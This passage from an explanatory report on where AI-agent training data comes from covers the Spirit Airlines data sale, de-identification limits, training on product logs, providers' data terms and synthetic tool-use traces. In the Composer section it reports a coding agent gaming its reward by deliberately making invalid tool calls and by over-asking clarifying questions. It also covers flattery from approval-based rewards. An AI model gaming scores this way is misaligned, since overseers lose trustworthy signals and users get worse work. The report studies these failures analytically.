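Privacy influenced who won the auction. Mercor, another training-data company, at one point offered the same $10 million on condition that it could use its own tools to remove identifying details. *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* (Willing, 2026) reports that Spirit's banker told the court the de-identification process might decide the outcome. Google had proposed using an outside firm, and Mercor finished as the reserve bidder at $7.5 million. The outside firm's independence was limited, because under the contract Google could choose the firm, paid it and could comment on its work, which had to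 satisfy Google. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) describes these as ordinary commercial terms that fall short of an independent audit.

### The privacy dispute

The Association of Flight Attendants, which represented Spirit's cabin crew, asked the court to keep its members' information out of the sale. The August list included 175,658 employee records going back to 1986, 3.4 million payroll records and 148,018 tax forms. The contract defined the details to be removed as those that someone could associate with "a consumer". The union argued that this protected passengers better than staff, though most of the sensitive material concerned staff. It also objected that the contract required referential integrity, which keeps related records linked. CWA, its parent union, warned that a reader could still reconstruct information about individuals or small groups. The flight attendants'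 president, Sara Nelson, said the employees had never consented.

Attorneys at the law firm Patterson Belknap argue in Law360's *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks* that bankruptcy law's privacy protections have gaps, particularly for employee information. The pilots' union thought some safety records should stay confidential even with names removed. Pilots and mechanics may report fewer mistakes if they think a liquidator might sell the reports.

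micro1 tried to use the dispute to its advantage. It offered $12.5 million in September, along with a review of a 1% sample of the cleaned data by an independent ombudsman. Its bid excluded disciplinary files and anything about collective bargaining, according to The Next Web's *AI startup micro1 bids $12.5M for Spirit’s records*. The sale nevertheless went to Google.

On 8 October, 121 members of Congress urged Google and Spirit to halt the deal (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*). They argued that removing names and email addresses may not protect people against modern AI. If the companies went ahead, the lawmakers wanted them to consult former employees about de-identification, exclude as much employee information as possible, limit how Google could use the rest, and commission an independent confidentiality review. Google replied that it wasn't trying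 to buy personal information, and that a third party would remove or de-identify it before Google received anything.

The flight attendants withdrew their objection to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google on 9 November, after Google agreed to exclude health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. An independent assessor chosen with the union would review the de-identified data, and Google promised not to try to re-identify anyone. Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that other unions also dropped their objections. Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (2026) reports that Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, finding that the procedures complied with data protection law.

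Some privacy specialists remain unconvinced. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a consumer privacy company, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset, somebody finds a way to connect its pieces. The August contract allowed Google to pass the data to others who accepted the same terms, and PPC Land found no limit on the number of transfers. In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argued in October that neither the employees nor their union could enforce Google's promise under contract law. Both are lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief supporting the union.

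### How well de-identification holds up

Research gives these critics a good deal of support. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each user's name with a number. This kept each person's searches together, much as referential integrity does for an employee's messages. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon traced one set to a woman in Georgia who had searched for local services and for people with her surname, though no single one of those searches would have identified her.

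Free text is hard to clean, even of obvious identifiers. Franck Dernoncourt and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network that found about 97% of them in a standard set of hospital notes, an excellent result at the time. If each of Spirit's emails contained two names, a tool that missed 3% would leave about six million in place. Current language models probably do better, and hospital notes differ from office email, so this estimate shows the scale of the job more than the likely number of misses.

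Removing every name from a company's messages would still leave clues to who wrote them. A Teams message about a knee operation and a transfer to Las Vegas might have only one possible author among a few hundred colleagues. Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to infer traits such as location, age and occupation from people's Reddit comments, and its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Passing the comments through a commercial anonymising tool reduced its accuracy, but many guesses were still right. A buyer or thief today would have a much more capable model.

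Google has made a version of this argument. Alan Chapell, a privacy attorney quoted by PPC Land, noticed that Google was resisting orders to share search data with rivals on the ground that anonymising it properly is almost impossible. European law is stricter about what counts as anonymous. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that pseudonymised data may still be personal, depending on whether the recipient can realistically identify anyone. That ruling doesn't govern an American liquidation, but its test is better than checking whether names have been removed.

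The exclusions are the most dependable protection in the November agreement, because no buyer can re-identify a medical file it never received. The assessor's review could catch careless work, but it can't rule out a match with information that someone publishes or steals later. The promise not to re-identify anyone covers deliberate attempts, but a model could also reveal details by accident. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2 could reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training text.

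### Who sells, and what goes missing

Removing sensitive records to make an archive safe to sell also makes it a less complete record of work. An agent meant to help managers may be trained on many holiday requests but hardly any investigations if disciplinary records are missing. Without safety records, it may learn much about scheduling maintenance but little about what happens after a mechanic reports a mistake. micro1 describes real business as full of "exceptions that require judgment", and some of the hardest are likely to be in the files that privacy rules remove.

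The companies that sell their records aren't typical of businesses in general. micro1 wants firms with more than 30 employees, established documentation and records in English. It gives priority to American firms, then to those in other Western markets. A family restaurant or a building firm that is run by phone won't qualify. Hospitals and law firms owe confidentiality to patients and clients, so they will find it harder to sell their records, even excellent ones.

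Failed companies are over-represented because liquidators have to raise money from whatever is left. A startup's archive may end after two years, before anyone has dealt with an annual audit or a ten-year-old contract. Spirit's last months of email come from people whose employer was collapsing, and they may have approved refunds or postponed purchases for reasons that wouldn't apply at a healthy airline. Other decisions in the archive may be sound, since dispatchers at a failing airline can be very good at their jobs, but training an agent to match historical choices doesn't separate the habits worth keeping from the rest.

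The archive also lacks the phone call between Dana and Lee. Offices settle many awkward questions by phone, sometimes because nobody wants a written record. Archives from similar firms would add more tickets closed as "late delivery, refunded" but no explanation of why some customers got the full amount, so the shop would have to ask Lee.

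## Logs of agents already in use

Reconstructing the lamp case from Dana's emails and tickets takes a good deal of guesswork. If an agent had handled the case, the harness could have saved the whole trajectory as it happened, in the format the model reads and writes. Such a log often includes the user's reaction too.

Most public detail about training on these logs comes from coding assistants. GitHub, which makes the assistant Copilot, may collect a user's prompts, the code around the cursor, file names and movements between files. It may also collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and record which outputs the user accepted or changed. GitHub first trained on sessions from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, and reports that acceptance rates then rose in several languages.

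Privacy settings keep many sessions out of training, and developers try to remove personal details from the rest. Anthropic, for example, unlinks sessions from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* Developers then select sessions to suit the training method. Supervised fine-tuning needs sessions that went well, while reinforcement learning also needs failures.

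### From a keypress to a score

The simplest case is a suggestion that the user either takes or ignores. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it. Pressing the Tab key accepts it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains on these reactions, using a simplified score: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected score for showing the suggestion is

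0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual score also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further edits.

Training then uses a policy gradient, which in the notation used earlier, for a single action, is

∇J(π) = E[R · ∇ log π(a | h)]

Here ∇ stands for the direction to adjust the model's weights. The formula makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The average must cover actions the current model chooses, so the existing log is out of date after each update. Cursor therefore had to release each new version to users and collect their reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

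The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

An agent that edits several files and runs commands gets less direct reactions, and most have more than one explanation.

| What the user does | Usual reading | Another possibility |
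|---|---|---|
| Keeps the edit | It was good | Nobody checked it |
| Undoes the edit | It was bad | The user changed their mind about the feature |
| Repeats the request in other words | The agent misunderstood | The first request was unclear |
| Leaves | The job is done | The user gave up |

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns mostly in simulated coding environments. It is easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, though, so Cursor also trains Composer on live sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Cursor published in March 2026, describe the cycle:

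1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model, and Cursor's software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into scores.
2. The training system adjusts the model's weights according to the scores.
3. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that has got worse.
4. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users, and collection starts again.

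A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The scores are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions. Because the cycle is short, nearly all of those sessions come from the version being trained.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which compare versions by giving them to different users. Agent edits persisted in the code base 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Latency, the wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many edits or messages these changes involve. The first two measures are close to the reactions that the training rewards, and they would improve if Composer became better at satisfying users without writing better code.

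Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make invalid tool calls deliberately, because Cursor discarded sessions that contained them. If a good result earns 1 and a bad one −1, an agent with a 20% chance of success can expect −0.6 from an honest attempt, and getting the session discarded avoids that penalty. Composer learned to do this on tasks where it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures.

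The other trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the score depended on the edits Composer made, and code it never wrote couldn't lower that part. Good programmers ask such questions too, but the scoring didn't penalize Composer for asking too many. Its rate of editing would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the score.

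Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object. They treat each trick as a bug report. This seems right for tricks that annoy people, but Cursor's monitoring, rather than user complaints, caught the excessive questions. A trick that pleased users might not show up in complaints or monitoring.

### When the user is happy and the work is wrong

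In the version of the lamp case where delivery was only five days late, the shop's rule allows a refund of just the delivery fee, but the agent refunds the full $64. The customer thanks it and clicks the thumbs-up. Judged by the customer's reaction, the session is excellent, but training on it would make overpayment more likely.

Even users who want correct work can misjudge it. Neil Perry and colleagues (2022) gave people programming tasks with security risks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win human approval. The models got better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at the tasks. On programming problems, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 18 percentage points.

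In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become too flattering. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It said this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Later events can correct some of these errors. A programmer may accept an edit at once and revert it a week later when something breaks, or a bug report may lead back to a particular line. Cursor's measure of whether edits persist captures some of this, but Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. At one release every five hours, Cursor could have released 67 newer versions within two weeks of an edit, so a revert that late is of little use for the next update.

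Cursor could still check the faster signal by taking a random sample of kept edits from each version and comparing how many users had reverted or repaired two weeks later. If users keep more edits at first but also revert more of them later, the faster signal is rewarding edits that don't last.

Reverts and bug reports are imperfect evidence too. A fault in code that nobody runs produces no report, and a team may remove sound code because its plans changed. In the shop, customers will complain about refunds that are too small but probably not about ones that are too large, so the shop would have to audit a random sample of all refunds. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to help, because users will be judging a finished result, though they will give feedback less often.

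### How a task disappears from the log

A product log contains only the work that people choose to give the agent. Suppose the shop's clerks start by giving the agent 1,000 delivery-date lookups and 1,000 damage claims a month. It gets every lookup right but only 40% of the claims. After half of the failures, the clerk involved starts handling one more claim a month by hand. The first month has 600 failures, so the agent gets 300 fewer claims in the second, and the number of claims it gets keeps falling by 30% a month.

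| Month | Lookups in the log | Damage claims in the log | Success rate across the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 490 | 80% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 168 | 91% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 20 | 99% |

The agent is no better in month 12 than in month 1, but a manager who watched only the success rate would think it had become almost perfect. The developer now has 50 lookups to train on for every claim, though claims are the only part of the job the agent still needs to learn. Even if the next model could handle 90% of claims, most clerks would have no reason to try the agent on claims again.

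The model's own choices further limit what the log contains. A Tab model that learns to make fewer suggestions also collects fewer reactions. If it estimates a 10% chance of acceptance for a kind of edit that users would accept 40% of the time, it will seldom show that edit, so the log will contain little data to correct the estimate. Some randomness in its choices helps, but training tends to make choices that appear bad rarer. Programmers also learn which requests suit the current version, and the next version then trains on those requests.

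The shop could break this cycle by sending the agent a random share of damage claims every month, with a clerk approving each decision before the shop pays any money. This takes staff time on work the agent does badly, so the shop may prefer to let the agent practise on invented claims in a simulated shop.

### What the providers' terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub may train on sessions from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and none of them trains on business customers' sessions by default. The rules are in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Data usage* and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Until 2025, Anthropic trained on sessions from personal accounts only if users opted in, as Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records. Anthropic asks new users to choose when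 they sign up.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | On by default | On unless the user turns it off | On by default since 24 April 2026 |
| Business accounts | Off by default | Off unless the customer opts in | Excluded |
| Retention | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to five years with training on; 30 days with it off | No period in the announcement |
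| Code | Includes tasks in Codex, its coding agent | Includes sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent | Includes private code that Copilot processes during use |

Opting out of training doesn't always cover all of a user's data. OpenAI has a separate switch for using additional context from a user's Codex environments, and turning off training in ChatGPT doesn't change it. GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", but that promise doesn't cover a private file that Copilot reads while helping its owner. If a user who has opted out gives a thumbs rating, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. By contrast, Anthropic stores only the rating from the short satisfaction survey in Claude Code, and if the user then agrees to share a transcript, Anthropic can't train on it.

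Connected accounts matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may read someone's email or files to do its job. OpenAI doesn't train on data taken directly from connected Google apps, with exceptions for text the user pastes in, conversations submitted as feedback and anything ChatGPT includes in its response. An email could therefore become training data if the agent quotes it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* likewise excludes raw content from connected services unless someone copies it into the conversation, but it includes data collected by Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser.

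These exclusions protect privacy but can leave gaps in a trajectory. If the shop's agent looked up order 4417 through a connected service, the training copy might contain the refund but not the delivery date that justified it.

Cursor may train on code, prompts and editor actions when Privacy Mode is off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, so Composer probably learns much more from individuals than from large companies with old, complicated code.

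A provider may also change owners after users accept its terms. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX launched Grok Bot, a personal agent that Cursor was developing. Switching training off later has a limited effect. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company then stops using a person's old and new sessions for future training, but the data stay in training runs already under way and in finished models.

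## Tool-use traces: how examples are made and filtered

A developer who has no product logs, or no permission to train on them, can generate traces. A strong model, the teacher, works through invented tasks, and the developer trains another model, the student, on the attempts that pass a check. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The developer can also generate extra traces for cases that a log lacks, such as damage claims.

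### What one trace contains

Stored as a training example, the lamp refund has six kinds of content.

| Part | In the lamp refund | Who wrote it | Does the student train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions and standing orders | Names, purposes and arguments of the three tools | Developer | No |
| User turn | Complaint about order 4417 | Customer | No |
| Reasoning | Nine days late is more than seven, so a full refund is due | Teacher | Yes |
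| Call with arguments | Refund tool: order 4417, $64, reason "late delivery" | Teacher | Yes |
| Result | Refund accepted | Shop's software | No |
| Final answer | $64 is on its way | Teacher | Yes |

In large collections, each trace comes with labels. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) contains 1.5 million traces, each labeled with the tools the task targets and a language model's scores for the task and the answer. In one trace, a user wants every "Q3 2024" in a policy document changed to "Q1 2025" and footnotes added to the last three sections. The scenario scored 5 out of 5 for realism, but the agent used only one of the three tools it needed, and its answer scored 2 for completeness. A developer who ignored the labels would train on this failed trace as a good example.

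### Why tool results stay out of the loss

Trainers usually mask tool results, so the student reads them but doesn't learn to produce them. Without the mask, the lamp trace would train the student to predict that order 4417 is a desk lamp costing $64, which wouldn't help it with a different order. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, masks results partly because a model could otherwise memorise the rows it retrieves. Reinforcement learning also needs the mask, because this kind of training makes the text in a good attempt more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to such training, points out that an unmasked run reinforces text the model never generated. The shop's agent could learn to write "refund accepted" itself instead of waiting for the tool.

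According to *ACC* (2026), the mask gives the model little direct training in combining evidence from scattered results, because the loss for a trace with n turns splits into n − 1 terms for choosing the next tool and one for the final answer. This objection seems right but is easy to overstate. The $64 in the refund call depends on both the delivery date and the shop's rule, so the student does learn to combine them, but only through a handful of tokens.

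*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) proposes counting tool results in the training loss as well, with a weight λ. Setting λ to 0 gives the usual mask, and setting it to 1 treats results like actions. This needs no extra data, because the model already reads the results. However, Singhal and colleagues found that training on tool responses made agents worse, which is a reason for caution.

The student's gains also depend on which of the teacher's turns it learns from. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports a test in which the student, Qwen3-32B, was trained on another model's command-line work. The student scored 20.6% when it learned from all the turns. Masking half of the turns in which the teacher looked up task-relevant information lowered the score to 17.6%, while masking the same number of less relevant look-ups lowered it only to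 19.7%.

### From a list of tools to a finished trace

Most production lines follow roughly these steps:

1. Choose the tools. Xu and colleagues found about 2,800 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting programs to AI models. They dropped servers that needed a login or that they couldn't reach over the web, tested the others and ended up with 495.
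2. Invent a task. A language model reads the tool descriptions and writes a request that requires one or more of the tools.
3. Remove duplicates. Doing this early saves the cost of solving the same task twice.
4. Generate an attempt. The teacher works through the task in the usual agent loop.
5. Run the calls or simulate them. The tools may be live services, working copies, or a language model that makes up plausible replies. *ASTRA* (2026) combines live tools with simulated ones, and makes a fifth of the simulated calls fail.
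6. Check the result. Software can compare the final database with a reference, or a language model can judge the whole trace.
7. Keep what passes.

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *ISE* that requests generated from a tool catalogue mirror the catalogue and leave out many of the things users ask for. Their software instead combined one of 965 invented personas with a few of 131 office and programming tasks and a level of complexity, and a model turned each combination into a request.

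This produced 43,956 distinct requests, but they were much less varied than that number suggests. Luo and colleagues measured their variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many completely different items would give the same variety. A set of identical requests scores 1. A random sample of 500 requests scored 51.3 and the full pool scored 61.6, so 88 times as many requests gave only 20% more variety. The score compares general meaning, so it may miss a changed date or amount that changes which decision is right.

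### How keeping successes favours easy tasks

Suppose the shop's developer invents 1,000 late-delivery tasks, of which the teacher solves 90%, and 1,000 damage claims, of which it solves 10%. One attempt at each gives 900 late-delivery traces and 100 damage-claim traces. Damage claims made up half of the tasks but make up only a tenth of the training set. In general, if type i is a share qᵢ of the tasks and the teacher solves a share pᵢ of them, its share of the kept traces is

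qᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼpⱼ

Extra attempts help only partly. With three attempts, the teacher solves a damage claim at least once with probability 1 − 0.9³, so 271 of the claims appear in the data instead of 100. But if the developer keeps every success, the expected totals are 2,700 and 300 traces, still nine to one. Keeping one trace per task improves the balance to 999 to 271 but discards more than half of the successful traces. In *APIGen-MT*, Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025) make up to three attempts and keep all the distinct successes, so they cover more of the hard tasks without necessarily fixing the balance.

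A better search by the teacher model can fix this. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an early large collection, used ChatGPT to write nearly 200,000 requests involving 16,464 functions of real web services. ChatGPT then tried to solve them, either by working straight through or by tree search, which let it abandon one approach, return to an earlier step and try another.

| Type of request | Requests written | Solved straight through | Solved with tree search |
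|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 87,413 | 37.8% | 58.0% |
| Several tools from one category | 84,815 | 40.6% | 70.6% |
| Several tools, possibly from different categories | 25,251 | 27.6% | 62.8% |

The last type makes up 12.8% of the requests. Multiplying the request counts by the pass rates gives an estimate of its share of the traces. It would make up 9.4% of about 74,000 traces if ChatGPT worked straight through, and 12.5% of about 126,000 with tree search. Qin and colleagues kept 126,486 traces, close to the second estimate. Repeating the straight-through attempts until they used as many resources as the search raised the pass rate on these requests only to 34.6%.

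The student model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, passed 66.7% of the test requests with tree search, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT. Two related models trained for conversation passed none. ChatGPT, which had written the requests and solved the training examples, also judged whether each attempt passed. Its verdicts matched those of human judges 87.1% of the time.

### A blueprint first, then a conversation

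Prabhakar and colleagues sought a firmer check, using the simulated shop and airline of Tau-Bench. In the first of two phases, a model writes a blueprint for each task. A blueprint for the lamp would contain the customer's situation, the one action that changes the database (a $64 refund on order 4417) and the information the customer should receive. Software runs the actions and tests them against the shop's rules, which the researchers rewrote as code. Several language models then vote on whether the actions meet the request. A rejected blueprint goes back to the model that wrote it, with the reasons for rejection. This feedback raised the share of blueprints that passed from 28% to 70%.

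In the second phase, one model plays the customer and GPT-4o acts as the agent. The customer doesn't know what tools exist and reveals details gradually, perhaps giving the order number only when the agent asks. To keep the customer on script, the model playing it drafts four replies at each turn and picks the best. The researchers kept the 67% of conversations in which the final database and the agent's answers matched the blueprint. Together, the two rates mean about 47 of every 100 proposed tasks become traces.

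Training raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on Tau-Bench from 38.2% to 56.2%, above the 52.9% of GPT-4o, its main teacher. A student model can outperform its teacher this way because the filter removes the teacher's failures from the training data. But the training examples were set in the same shop as the test, with the same tools and rules. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a fairer comparison because it uses different tools. The trained Llama model got 75.1% of BFCL's multi-turn tasks right and GPT-4o at most 47.6%, though Llama's training also included other tool-use data.

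### Live tools without an answer key

Xu and colleagues used live services as tools and had no reference answers. Their software checked whether the calls worked and whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order. A language model then rated each trace for completeness and conciseness. Xu and colleagues used only the 119,300 best-rated traces for fine-tuning, less than 8% of the collection.

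A third of those contain no tool calls. The researchers made them by pairing requests with another server's tools, so that the right response was to decline or look for an alternative. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B correctly left irrelevant tools alone in 68.5% of cases. Training on ordinary single-request traces, all of which contain a tool call, lowered this to 46.9%. Adding the traces without calls raised it to 77.9%.

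Training on single-request traces also lowered the model's success rate in Tau-Bench's shop from 44.5% to 37.0%. With the full mixture, which included longer conversations, the rate reached 48.5%. Each addition made the training set larger as well as more varied, so size may have contributed to the final gain, but it can't explain why the single-request traces lowered the rate.

Excluding tools that need a login made the collection easier to build but less representative of office work. Xu and colleagues mention Notion and GitHub among the services this left out.

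### Choosing behaviours instead of topics

*BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding new topics to training data may add few new skills. An agent that looks up a customer's ID to find an order, for example, does much the same thing as one that looks up a passenger's ID to find a booking. The researchers used a language model to sort the patterns in public traces into 100 behaviours, such as recovering from an error, and generated tasks that require particular combinations of them. A trace is kept only if it passes the task's own checker and a language model finds all the target behaviours in it.

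After each round of training, Huang and colleagues measure the student's success rate sₖ for each behaviour on separate tasks. They then divide the next batch of tasks in proportion to failure:

share for behaviour k = (1 − sₖ) / Σⱼ (1 − sⱼ)

If the student succeeds at 90% of ID look-ups and 40% of error recoveries, recoveries get six times as many new tasks as look-ups. This counteracts the bias towards easy tasks, as long as the teacher can solve the new ones.

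Using Qwen3-8B as the student, they compared this with tasks generated without behavioural targets. The scores are for BFCL's multi-turn tasks and Tau²-Bench, the successor to Tau-Bench.

| Training | BFCL | Tau²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 30.0% |
| 4,000 tasks, no targets | 42.4% | 22.6% |
| 16,000 tasks, no targets | 45.6% | 24.3% |
| 4,000 tasks with targets | 48.5% | 44.8% |
| 10,000 tasks, equal shares for all behaviours | 47.5% | 48.9% |
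| 10,000 tasks, shares by failure rate | 52.3% | 50.7% |

Quadrupling the untargeted data barely helped. On Tau²-Bench, the student did worse with this data than with no training, which suggests that the data had some other flaw and was a weak baseline. The comparison with equal shares is stricter and shows an advantage of 4.8 points on BFCL and 1.8 on Tau²-Bench. Differences of a point or two may be noise, since the airline score within Tau²-Bench fell from 51.9% to 34.0% between two rounds.

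Huang and colleagues finished training with reinforcement learning. The final model averaged 40.6% across three benchmarks, compared with 27.8% for the original model. Reinforcement learning raised the BFCL score by a point but lowered the Tau²-Bench score by 2.6 points, so nearly all the improvement on these two tests came from the traces.

### Traces rebuilt from finished code

In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took about 300,000 code repositories from GitHub and had a language model invent the steps that could have produced each one. The model wrote a project brief and decided the order of the files. For each file, it then wrote some reasoning, calls to read related files and a call to write the new one. None of these calls ran. Software then replaced the invented file contents with the real ones from the repository.

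To search for better reasoning, a model then proposes two alternatives to each invented thought, and software keeps the better one if it makes the real code easier to predict. Three rounds of this more than doubled the amount of reasoning in parts of the traces.

Zeng and colleagues continued pre-training Llama-3-8B on 20 billion tokens. They filled 12% of the mixture with either the raw repositories or the rebuilt traces and kept the rest the same. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model scored 34.8% with raw code and 37.2% with the traces with improved reasoning, a difference of four problems. On a test of basic agent skills, it scored 29.0% with raw code, 29.7% with improved reasoning and 30.1% with the original reasoning, so the search didn't help there.

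These gains are small but required no extra training tokens. The traces leave out much of what makes programming hard, because they show each file in its final form and contain few wrong turns. The rearranged pull requests in *daVinci-Dev* have the same weakness.

### A few excellent traces or many ordinary ones

The number of traces is a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

| Source | Base model | Traces used | Test | Before | After |
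|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhakar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 5,000 published, plus other data | Tau-Bench | 38.2% | 56.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 119,300 | Tau-Bench | 38.8% | 42.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 119,300 | BFCL | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Over 9,000, then reinforcement learning | Average of three | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 23,132 | ClawEval (command-line tasks) | 19.3% | 37.7% |

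*LIMI* (2025) makes the boldest case for small training sets. Its model, trained on 78 carefully chosen traces of coding and research work, scored 73.5% on the AgencyBench benchmark, well ahead of models trained on up to 128 times as many examples. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) also got better coding agents from less but higher-quality data, using models with 30 to 355 billion parameters.

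These are large models with plenty of relevant skill before fine-tuning. The *LIMI* model was fine-tuned from GLM-4.5, which its developers had already trained for agent work. *LIMI* concludes that autonomy comes from careful selection rather than abundant data, but the 78 traces may only have brought out skills the model had already learned in earlier and much larger training.

Models trained from scratch need far more data. *ZeroHero* (2026) trains tiny agents this way, including one with 10 million parameters that has to complete household tasks and ask about unclear instructions. It completed 5.2% of tasks after training on the smallest set, 7.5% with 8,020 recorded steps, and 67.2% with the largest set. The small gain up to 8,020 steps was therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding more data.

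*Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026) trained a pre-trained model of 1.7 billion parameters. The model completed 72.4% of unfamiliar tasks after 404 demonstrations and 76.9% after 808, while its teacher completed 88.1%. The format of the traces mattered more than their number. With 404 demonstrations in a different format, the model completed only 5.0%, largely because software often couldn't find a valid action in its output.

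A small set also has to be broad. When Luo and colleagues drew their requests from three domains instead of ten, with the same training budget, the ClawEval score fell from 37.7% to 28.9%. For the shop, a few dozen good traces might teach a strong model the refund procedure, provided they included damage claims, but they probably wouldn't be enough for a weak model.

### Do failed attempts help?

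Most filters favor traces without errors. Xu and colleagues removed traces in which a tool returned a failure. That rule would probably have excluded the lamp refund, because its first refund call lacked a reason code. The rule also removes a larger share of long traces. If each call has an independent 5% chance of failing, the filter keeps about 70% of traces with seven calls and 21% of those with thirty.

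Luo and colleagues kept errors in runs that eventually succeeded, and their traces average 29 calls. The agent works on a real command line. In one trace, GitHub rejects its access token, and the simulated user, a product manager, decides to continue with local files. The agent then writes a script, runs it and schedules it to run again. A run counts as complete when the simulated user is satisfied, which happened for 46.3% of the original requests. Because the user judges by the agent's replies, an agent that wrongly reports success might pass.

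The evidence that the errors themselves help is weak, because Luo and colleagues didn't train a model on traces without them. They cut every trace after the user's first request, which lowered the ClawEval score to 28.1%, but this also removed the rest of the conversation, not just any recoveries in it. Realistic errors in the data evidently don't guarantee a more robust or safer agent. The 8-billion-parameter student's score for coping with disrupted tool results rose from 0.925 to 0.959, but the score of a 32-billion-parameter student trained on the same traces fell from 0.947 to 0.757, and its safety score fell from 0.939 to 0.705.

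Failed attempts may be more useful if only parts of them are kept. Ye and colleagues extract the valuable stretches from attempts that went badly overall. Prabhakar and colleagues discard failures, but they call this a limitation and suggest using failures as a contrast to the successes. For errors that the agent repairs, the method Wang and colleagues used for human recordings is a sensible compromise. In the lamp trace, the faulty refund call and the error message would stay in the student's input, but the student would train only on the corrected call. It would then be shown how to recover without being trained to leave out the reason code.

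### When the teacher belongs to a rival

OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms have a similar rule. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said the abilities the labs were after included tool use and coding by agents. Anthropic considers distillation, which trains one model on another's output, a legitimate method and noted that labs routinely apply it to their own models.

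DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on the R1 model. It said it hadn't deliberately added OpenAI's output to the pre-training data, but that some web pages it collected contained answers from OpenAI's models. That statement came before Anthropic's accusation and doesn't answer it.

Developers can avoid the dispute by choosing a teacher whose licence allows this use. Xu and colleagues generated their traces with three models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3-32B, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

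## Simulated environments: how they are built and what they teach

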